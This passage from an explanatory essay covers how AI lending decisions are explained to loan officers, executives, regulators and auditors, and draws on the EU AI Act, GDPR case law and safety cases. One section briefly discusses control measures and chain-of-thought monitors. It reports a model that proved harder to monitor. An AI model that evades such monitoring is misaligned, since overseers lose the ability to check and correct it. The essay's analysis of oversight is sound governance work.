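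The trials support much of this view. Heatmaps didn't protect clinicians from a biased model, while a test that reported results separately by age could have exposed the bias before any clinician used the model. But a test needs right answers to compare with the model's. Kawakami and colleagues point out that people disagree about the right answer in child welfare. A model can also predict removals from home very accurately without showing which families need an investigation. In lending, the lender seldom learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

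Testing also depends on someone thinking of the right test. The pneumonia model that Lipton described did well on past records, but an explanation could have revealed its flaw to a doctor who knew how hospitals treat patients with asthma. Rudin shares the doubts about post-hoc explanations, but she recommends models that people can read.

Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify who is deciding. A director choosing a fraud model should care most about how often it is wrong and for whom. Even if the officer with a refusal in front of her knows that 95 per cent of the model's refusals are correct, she still needs some way to find out whether this one is wrong.

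### Executives who choose a system

Very little evidence exists about what executives need. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* states that managers use explanations to keep operations reliable, investigate unexpected behaviour and justify outputs to customers, and that explanations can make an organisation more willing to adopt a system. These claims are plausible, but they come from the paper's own analysis, not from a study of managers. Hoffman and colleagues came closer by including procurement staff in their 18 interviews, but researchers seem to have run no trials with executives like those they have run with clinicians.

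An executive can still learn from those trials what to ask for. Vaccaro's results show that she needs the accuracy of the officers alone, the system alone and the two together. A demonstration that officers do better with the system leaves out the accuracy of the system alone. She should also ask for separate results on cases where the system was wrong. If officers overturn 30 of 100 wrong refusals without explanations and 20 with them, the explanations are doing harm, even if officers like them and overall accuracy has gone up.

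Executives also influence how much their staff rely on a system. In Allegheny County, supervisors must follow an extra procedure to disagree with the highest scores, but not to agree with them. If the lender's director asks for a written reason whenever an officer challenges a refusal, busy officers will probably challenge fewer, whatever explanations they receive. The director could instead ask for a brief reason for a random sample of all decisions, so that agreeing is no longer easier.

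### One refusal, explained to a loan officer

The applicant who cleared her debts with £6,000 from her sister has 68 points, enough to pass the scorecard, but the fraud model has blocked her application. A developer would want every component's version number and the results of several reruns. The loan officer can't change the model, so she needs a short note that tells her what to check and what she is allowed to do:

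| What the note says | What the officer can do with it |
|---|---|
| The fraud check blocked this application. The credit score is 68, which is a pass. | Look into the possible fraud and not the applicant's ability to repay |
| The main trigger was one deposit of £6,000, highlighted on the attached statement. | Confirm in seconds that the deposit is there |
| The fraud check has no information about who sent the money or why. | Ask the applicant |
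| Staff traced the money in a random sample of 50 similar cases. In 31, it was an honest gift or sale. | Treat the refusal as doubtful |
| If the sender confirms the gift and supplies a bank statement, you may send the case to the fraud team for review. | Start a review instead of passing on the refusal |

How suspicious the officer should be depends heavily on the error rate. If the sample had contained two honest cases instead of 31, the officer should be far more suspicious of the deposit, even though the model's reasons would be the same. Someone therefore has to repeat the sample whenever the lender changes the fraud model.

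The note leaves out the fraud score of 0.81, because the officer can't judge whether 0.81 is too high. It also leaves out the developer's finding that two deposits of £3,000 would have got through. The finding is accurate, but an officer who passed it on would teach applicants how to avoid the check. The document reader's mistake about income doesn't belong in the explanation either, because correcting it wouldn't change the result. The officer should still be able to report the mistake.

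The lender could test the note on past applications for which the fraud team has already traced the money. Half the officers would see the note, and the other half would see only the refusal and the fraud score. The lender could compare how many mistaken refusals each group challenges, how many correct ones it challenges, and how long it takes.

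## Regulators, courts and auditors: legal texts and supervisory practice

A loan officer may have ten minutes to judge a refusal, which a governance body usually reviews months later. The body must decide whether the lender was allowed to use the system, whether it treated applicants lawfully, and who must correct any mistake.

Laws and supervisory guidance mostly deal with who is responsible, what the developers tested, what has changed, and how people can contest a decision. They seldom require an account of what happens inside a model. This makes compliance easier for a lender whose system has five components, because it can record who approved a neural network even if nobody can explain the network's outputs. But many of the rules were written for a finished product from one company, and the lender keeps changing its system and rents part of it.

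### What the EU's AI Act requires

Suppose the British lender also lends in the EU. Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes a system's *provider*, which develops it or has it developed, from its *deployer*, which uses it, and the lender is both.

| Provision | Who receives the information | What it covers | Start date for credit assessment |
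|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Authorities | Design, data, tests, risks and changes | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13 | The deployer | Purpose, accuracy, limitations and how to interpret the output | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 | Staff who oversee the system | What they need to interpret, override or stop it | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | The affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, at least on paper |

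Annex IV comes closest to requiring an explanation of how a system works. It calls for a description of the general logic of the algorithms, the main design choices and how the software components feed into one another, as well as test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. An engineer could supply all of this for the fraud model without knowing why it gave one applicant a risk of 0.81. Authorities can demand the source code of a high-risk system, but only if they need it and other ways of checking have proved insufficient.

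Article 14 sets more ambitious goals for the staff overseeing a system than for the model itself. Providers must design systems so that these staff can interpret the output and stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much. In the trials with clinicians and online workers, many people followed wrong advice even when the explanation contained a clue that it was wrong. A provider could therefore supply everything on the list and still leave staff unable to catch the system's mistakes.

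The dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its preamble, the delay occurred because technical standards and the national bodies that will supervise the Act were not ready on time. High-risk systems built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028 to comply.

The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a later chapter, and according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), the general start date of 2 August 2026 didn't change. On a literal reading, a refused applicant can already demand an explanation. However, the rules that define a high-risk system are in one of the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk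 until December 2027, and the text doesn't settle the question.

The applicant who cleared her debts with £6,000 from her sister may have no right under the Act to an explanation of the fraud model that blocked her. The Act's entry on creditworthiness makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, and the lender could argue that this covers the model. She could reply that the five components together decide who gets credit. If the lender's argument succeeded, adding a fraud model would have reduced her legal right to an explanation as well as making the explanation harder to give.

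### What counts as meaningful information

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The main ruling on this phrase is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

The case concerned a phone contract costing €10 a month. An operator turned down a customer, known as CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally in calculating her score. The information she received even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

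A court in Vienna asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer.

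The Court of Justice instead held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company must still provide this explanation when its system is complex.

The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. This would answer the "how to be that" question from the loan example, and an applicant could act on the answer without seeing the whole points table.

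Even if accurate, such an answer wouldn't show CK whether the company had treated women or people from certain districts worse than others, because that requires comparing many people's results. The judges also did not say that the change has to be the smallest one that would alter the result. This makes the duty easier to meet for a system with many components, where finding the smallest change can take a lot of computation, but it also lets a company choose a less useful example.

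CK also asked whether she could check that the explanation was true. The ruling gives her a right to verify her own data. If a company claims that the rest of the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would reveal a business secret.

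This division of work makes sense in principle, because the applicant gets a short explanation and someone with access to the full system can check its fidelity. In practice, it depends on authorities having the skill and time to do so. An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK more information or better reasons for withholding it, and the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later.

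The GDPR right is also limited to decisions "based solely" on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that a score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 extends to decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output, as agentliability.eu's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains, so a lender couldn't avoid it by having an officer confirm the result.

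### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to state the specific principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score. The official commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

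The commentary allows several methods of picking the reasons from a scorecard. A lender can look for the inputs on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed. It can also compare her with all applicants. Suppose these are the averages for the two inputs on which she did worst:

| Input | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
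| Debt compared with income | 6 | 11 | 13 |
| Late payments | 8 | 14 | 14 |

Compared with people who narrowly passed, the applicant is 6 points behind on late payments and 5 on debt, so late payments are her main problem. Compared with everyone, she is 7 points behind on debt and 6 on late payments, so debt is her main problem. Both answers are correct, so an examiner checking the lender's letters would need to know which comparison the lender used.

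Four reasons can cover most of what a six-input scorecard did, but not what a model like Ozechi's fraud detector did, because it relied a little on each of very many inputs. Under the American rule, applicants also learn why they failed but not what change would have been enough. The European judges treated describing such a change as a possible form of explanation.

### Bank guidance that stops at language models

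American bank supervisors have long relied on guidance about *model risk*, the danger of losses from wrong or misused models. In the best-known version, from 2011, they told banks to have models challenged by qualified people who hadn't built them. These people were to examine each model's design, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened.

On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced this guidance, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the OCC, which supervises national banks. They also withdrew a 1997 guide for examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance creates no enforceable standards (FindKnowDo, *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*). It is meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according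 to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

The regulators left out generative and agentic AI, explaining that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker. Other AI models are still covered.

If the lender were a large American bank, the guidance would cover its scorecard and fraud model but not its agent or its document reader, which supplies the scorecard's income figure. A reviewer could confirm that the scorecard adds up its points correctly and predicts repayment well, but no one would be similarly instructed to check why an applicant who earns £30,000 appears to earn £27,000. A careful reviewer would trace the figure anyway, because a model can't be sound if its inputs are wrong. Protiviti reports that the regulators have promised to ask for information about AI models, so the gap may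 be temporary.

### Supervisors who doubt the explanation tools

*Managing Explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), published by the Bank for International Settlements, found that most existing guidance on model risk doesn't mention explainability. Supervisors imply the need for it when they ask banks to document, validate and monitor their models and have them independently reviewed, because all of this is harder if nobody can say why a model behaves as it does.

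Pérez-Cruz and colleagues don't think post-hoc explanations solve the problem, because these can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading. They suggest that supervisors accept some models with limited explainability if the models perform better and the bank has adequate safeguards. This resembles Rao's proposal to set a tolerable error for each purpose.

For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, they suggest limiting where banks can use complex AI or setting an output floor. If the standard formula requires £100 million and the bank's own model produces a figure of £50 million, a floor of 72.5 per cent of the standard figure means the bank must hold £72.5 million. The supervisor can therefore limit the damage from a wrong model without understanding how it works. A refused loan applicant has no equivalent protection, because a decision to approve or refuse has no middle value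 at which a regulator could set a floor.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute took a broader view of explanations in *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020). Their guidance describes six types, here applied to the applicant with the £6,000 deposit:

| Type | What the lender would explain |
|---|---|
| Rationale | The deposit raised the fraud model's estimate above the limit |
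| Responsibility | Who built and approved the system, and whom she can ask for a review |
| Data | Which of her records the system used, and where they came from |
| Fairness | How the lender checks that it doesn't treat some groups worse |
| Safety and performance | How often the system is wrong, and how the lender tests it |
| Impact | How the system's use may affect her and others |

Only the rationale explains how the system reached this result. A lender could give the other five even if the fraud model were a complete black box, though it would need good records and test results.

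International principles have a similar emphasis, including several reviewed in *Algorithmic Governance for Explainability* (Pi, 2023). The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, says people should be able to challenge an outcome using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. NIST, the American standards institute, comes closer to asking about inner workings. One of its four principles for explainable AI is that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced its output. Few of the other texts state this so directly, although a contested decision can depend on whether the explanation is accurate.

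### When a change calls for a new assessment

A governance body can judge only the version of a system that it examines. Under the AI Act, a provider must repeat its assessment of a high-risk system after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that was not planned for in the first assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its purpose. For credit systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

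The loan system shows how hard the line is to draw. These are probable answers, since no authority has ruled on such a case:

| Change | Is a new assessment needed? |
|---|---|
| The lender refits the scorecard each year by a procedure it described in advance | Probably not |
| Staff add an override rule for one new branch | Unclear, because it depends on how many decisions change |
| A language model starts to supply the income figure | Probably, because accuracy now depends on it |
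| An agent starts to request papers and keep notes | Probably |
| The supplier replaces the language model behind the agent | Perhaps, but the lender may not know about it |

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the lender reruns past applications after each change and orders a new assessment only if more than 5 per cent of decisions differ from the previous version. Ten changes that each alter 1 per cent of decisions would not trigger an assessment, but together they could make up to 10 per cent of decisions differ from those of the last assessed version. The lender can avoid this by comparing each new version with the last one it fully assessed.

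The Digital Omnibus makes design changes even more important legally. Apart from its bans on certain practices, the Act applies to a high-risk system already in use before the new start date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private lender that introduced its system in November 2027 and never redesigned it might never have to write the technical documentation.

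This rule spares companies the expense of reconstructing records for old systems, but it also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and to describe later redesigns as minor. The exempt systems may be the ones outsiders most need documentation for, because their designers have left. A lender that adds a useful safety check could also bring its whole system under the Act, which it would avoid by leaving a known weakness alone.

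### Who explains a system with several suppliers

A phone operator refused CK a contract because of another company's score, and the scoring company owed her an explanation. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a borrower would instead go to the lender that used the system, but the lender may not have the answer. The subpostmasters and the Post Office were in a similar position when Fujitsu held Horizon's log of known errors.

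The AI Act makes one company, the provider, responsible to the authorities for a complete high-risk system, and the Omnibus strengthens the provider's position with its suppliers. The provider and anyone who supplies it with a model, tool or service must agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. Authorities can now fine companies that fail to meet these duties.

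When someone turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must also share its documentation, the system's known limitations and how it fails, and give the new provider access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly in advance that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. Most suppliers of general AI tools have a reason to do so. If a supplier does, a lender whose agent relies on its tool would have to build its case without the supplier's records or use a different tool.

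The lender would want its written agreement with the supplier of the agent's rented model to include notice before the version changes, continued access to the old version for a fixed period, and permission to show test results to regulators. Without the old version, nobody can rerun the agent to find out why it asked one applicant for extra papers. Even with these terms, the supplier may be unable to explain the model's behaviour, because the researchers who build such models can explain only part of it.

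### System cards and safety cases

The companies that train the most capable models publish *system cards*, which describe a model's risks, tests and safeguards. The company chooses the tests and writes the text, but a card can still include unfavorable results. OpenAI, for example, reported in its card for GPT-6 Astra that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

A long system card can also be incomplete. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, notes that OpenAI published a 60-page system card and a 100-page technical paper with GPT-4 but disclosed neither its training data nor its number of parameters. He adds that an output could be due to the training data, one of several stages of training, or the filters and other software around the model. A description of each doesn't show which one caused a particular output.

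A *safety case* goes a step further than a list of test results. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument for advanced AI:

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Control measures would stop it if it tried.
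- It could cause one but can be trusted not to.
- Trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe.

The first argument requires little knowledge of how a model works internally, because good tests may show that the model lacks a dangerous ability. As models gain abilities, developers can no longer use this argument and have to argue from control or trust instead. If the control measure is a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, a decline like Astra's weakens the case even if the model behaves better on average.

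The main advantage of a safety case is that reviewers can challenge each step. The lender could write a short one for its fraud model, arguing that the model refuses few honest people, staff review doubtful refusals, and applicants can appeal. The sample in which 31 of 50 traced deposits were honest would immediately undermine the first step, whereas reviewers might overlook the same figure in a long appendix of test results. But a safety case can leave out the most important danger, and a persuasive structure may make that omission harder to notice.

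### What auditors can see

Someone outside the company can check these documents, and Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of frontier AI developers. What an audit can establish depends on the access auditors get. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds, including these:

| Access | What auditors can use | What they could learn about the £6,000 deposit |
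|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs they choose and the system's outputs | One large deposit leads to refusal, and two smaller ones don't |
| White-box | The model's weights and internal activations | How strongly the fraud model reacts to large deposits, and whether retraining changes this |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, data and the developers' own test results | Why the lender introduced version 3.2, and what it knew about honest deposits |

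Black-box tests are poor at detecting rare failures. If an auditor submits 300 random applications and finds no unjustified refusals, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that the lender unjustifiably refuses fewer than about 1 per cent of all applications. For a lender that handles 50,000 applications a year, that could still mean almost 500 unjustified refusals. A fault that affects one applicant in 100,000 would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of appearing in the sample, whereas someone who could read the override rules might find it in an afternoon.

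Casper and colleagues also point out that black-box access prevents auditors from studying a system's components separately. This matters more with each function the lender adds. An auditor who sees only the final refusal cannot easily tell whether it resulted from a fault in the document reader or a strict scorecard.

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should have white-box and outside-the-box access. Companies worry that this could expose trade secrets or let someone steal a model. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work on the company's premises or through restricted software, under legal agreements. Their argument seems strongest for documents and internal test results, which auditors can read with existing skills. White-box access allows tougher tests, but it doesn't yet provide a full explanation, as the limits of circuit tracing show.

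Companies can also set conditions on access. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack saw far more than most auditors do, but OpenAI chose the period they studied. Regulators can rely less on companies' goodwill. Under the Digital Omnibus, the EU's AI Office can order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them, question staff during inspections, and require companies to keep data. It can enforce some of these demands with penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

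That power comes closer than most of the other rules to requiring an explanation of a system's inner workings, though the text doesn't define an adequate explanation. It mainly covers systems built by the developer of their general-purpose model, and AI on very large online platforms. The lender rents its language model from another company, so national authorities would remain responsible for supervising its system.

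### Explanations owed to the public

Under most of these rules, explanations go to an applicant, a customer or an official. Lazar argues that people who exercise power through AI owe explanations primarily to the whole political community. He starts from the idea that power over others needs justification even if its holder uses it for good ends. The holder must also follow proper procedures and have a right to the power. In a democracy, that right comes from the people's authorisation.

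He then argues that neither condition can hold in secret. In one of his examples, a town deputises 100 litter constables through a secret random draw and keeps no record. The next day, a stranger orders you to pick up litter but can't prove he is a constable. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the stranger authority, because nobody can tell whether he has it. Similarly, people can't hold a powerful organisation to its rules if they can't find out whether it follows them.

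Explanations must therefore enable a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether an organisation is using its power properly. Lazar thinks it is enough that the organisation can provide explanations, or the material for them, when asked. It need not explain every decision separately, and citizens need not understand every detail. Explaining the decision system as a whole may often be more useful than explaining single cases.

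Lazar's standard gives a reason to publish error rates and rules even if no applicant complains. An applicant who was rightly refused may have no grievance of her own, but on Lazar's view the public could still object if nobody could tell how the lender decides. The argument applies less clearly to a small lender, because Lazar is mainly concerned with high-stakes power that governs people, and an applicant can usually go elsewhere. It fits a credit agency whose score nearly every lender uses much better.

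The phrase "reasonably competent" also raises a practical problem, because many participants in the experiments on small models made mistakes with far simpler rules than the lender's. Citizens would probably have to rely on journalists, auditors and campaign groups to study the material, so the organisation would have to publish enough for these groups to check its claims.

Lazar also believes that computational systems will inevitably become more complex, because adding parts is often worthwhile and nobody has to understand the whole system for it to work. That incentive is strong, but regulation could weaken it. If a lender had to explain to a regulator how a new component affects the others before using it, some additions would no longer be worthwhile.

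### One refusal, explained to a regulator

Suppose the applicant with the £6,000 deposit complains and a regulator asks for the file. The regulator wants to know whether the lender treated her properly and how many other people are in the same position, whereas a developer wanted to know which component to repair and the loan officer wanted to know what to check.

| The regulator's question | What the file contains |
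|---|---|
| What happened? | She had 68 points, which is a pass, but fraud model 3.2 gave a risk of 0.81, above the limit of 0.70. The file lists the version of all five components, with their inputs and outputs. |
| Who is responsible? | The manager who approved version 3.2, the officer who handled the case, and the supplier of the agent's language model |
| What changed? | Version 3.1 would have approved her. The file gives the reason for the update and the number of past decisions it reversed. |
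| What did the lender test? | Results from before the release, including the frauds caught and honest applicants refused, and a later sample of 50 similar cases, 31 of them honest |
| What did it tell her? | The letter, which says that one deposit had no confirmed source and that proof of a gift would lead to a review |
| Could she contest it? | The date of her complaint, the person who reviewed it, and the result |
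| What else went wrong? | The document reader missed £3,000 of income, which made no difference here but may have affected others |

The sample of 50 may be the most important entry. It suggests that about 62 per cent of such refusals affect honest people, although with so few cases the true share could be from about 48 to 74 per cent. If version 3.2 refused 400 people a year over a single large deposit, roughly 190 to 300 of them would be honest. The regulator could reasonably order the lender to review all 400 cases, regardless of why the fraud model reacts to large deposits.

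The lender must keep a working copy of version 3.2 of the fraud model, the applicant's original data and the agent's original output, so that an examiner can rerun the case and confirm that the recorded path is accurate. The file doesn't have to describe the model's parameters.

The regulator's file should include the developer's finding that two deposits of £3,000 would have passed the check, but the applicant's letter should not. The finding is evidence that the check may stop honest people who pay off their debts openly and miss dishonest people who split their deposits. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, a European lender that wanted to withhold such a finding as a trade secret would have to show it to the authority or court, which would decide how much the applicant may see.
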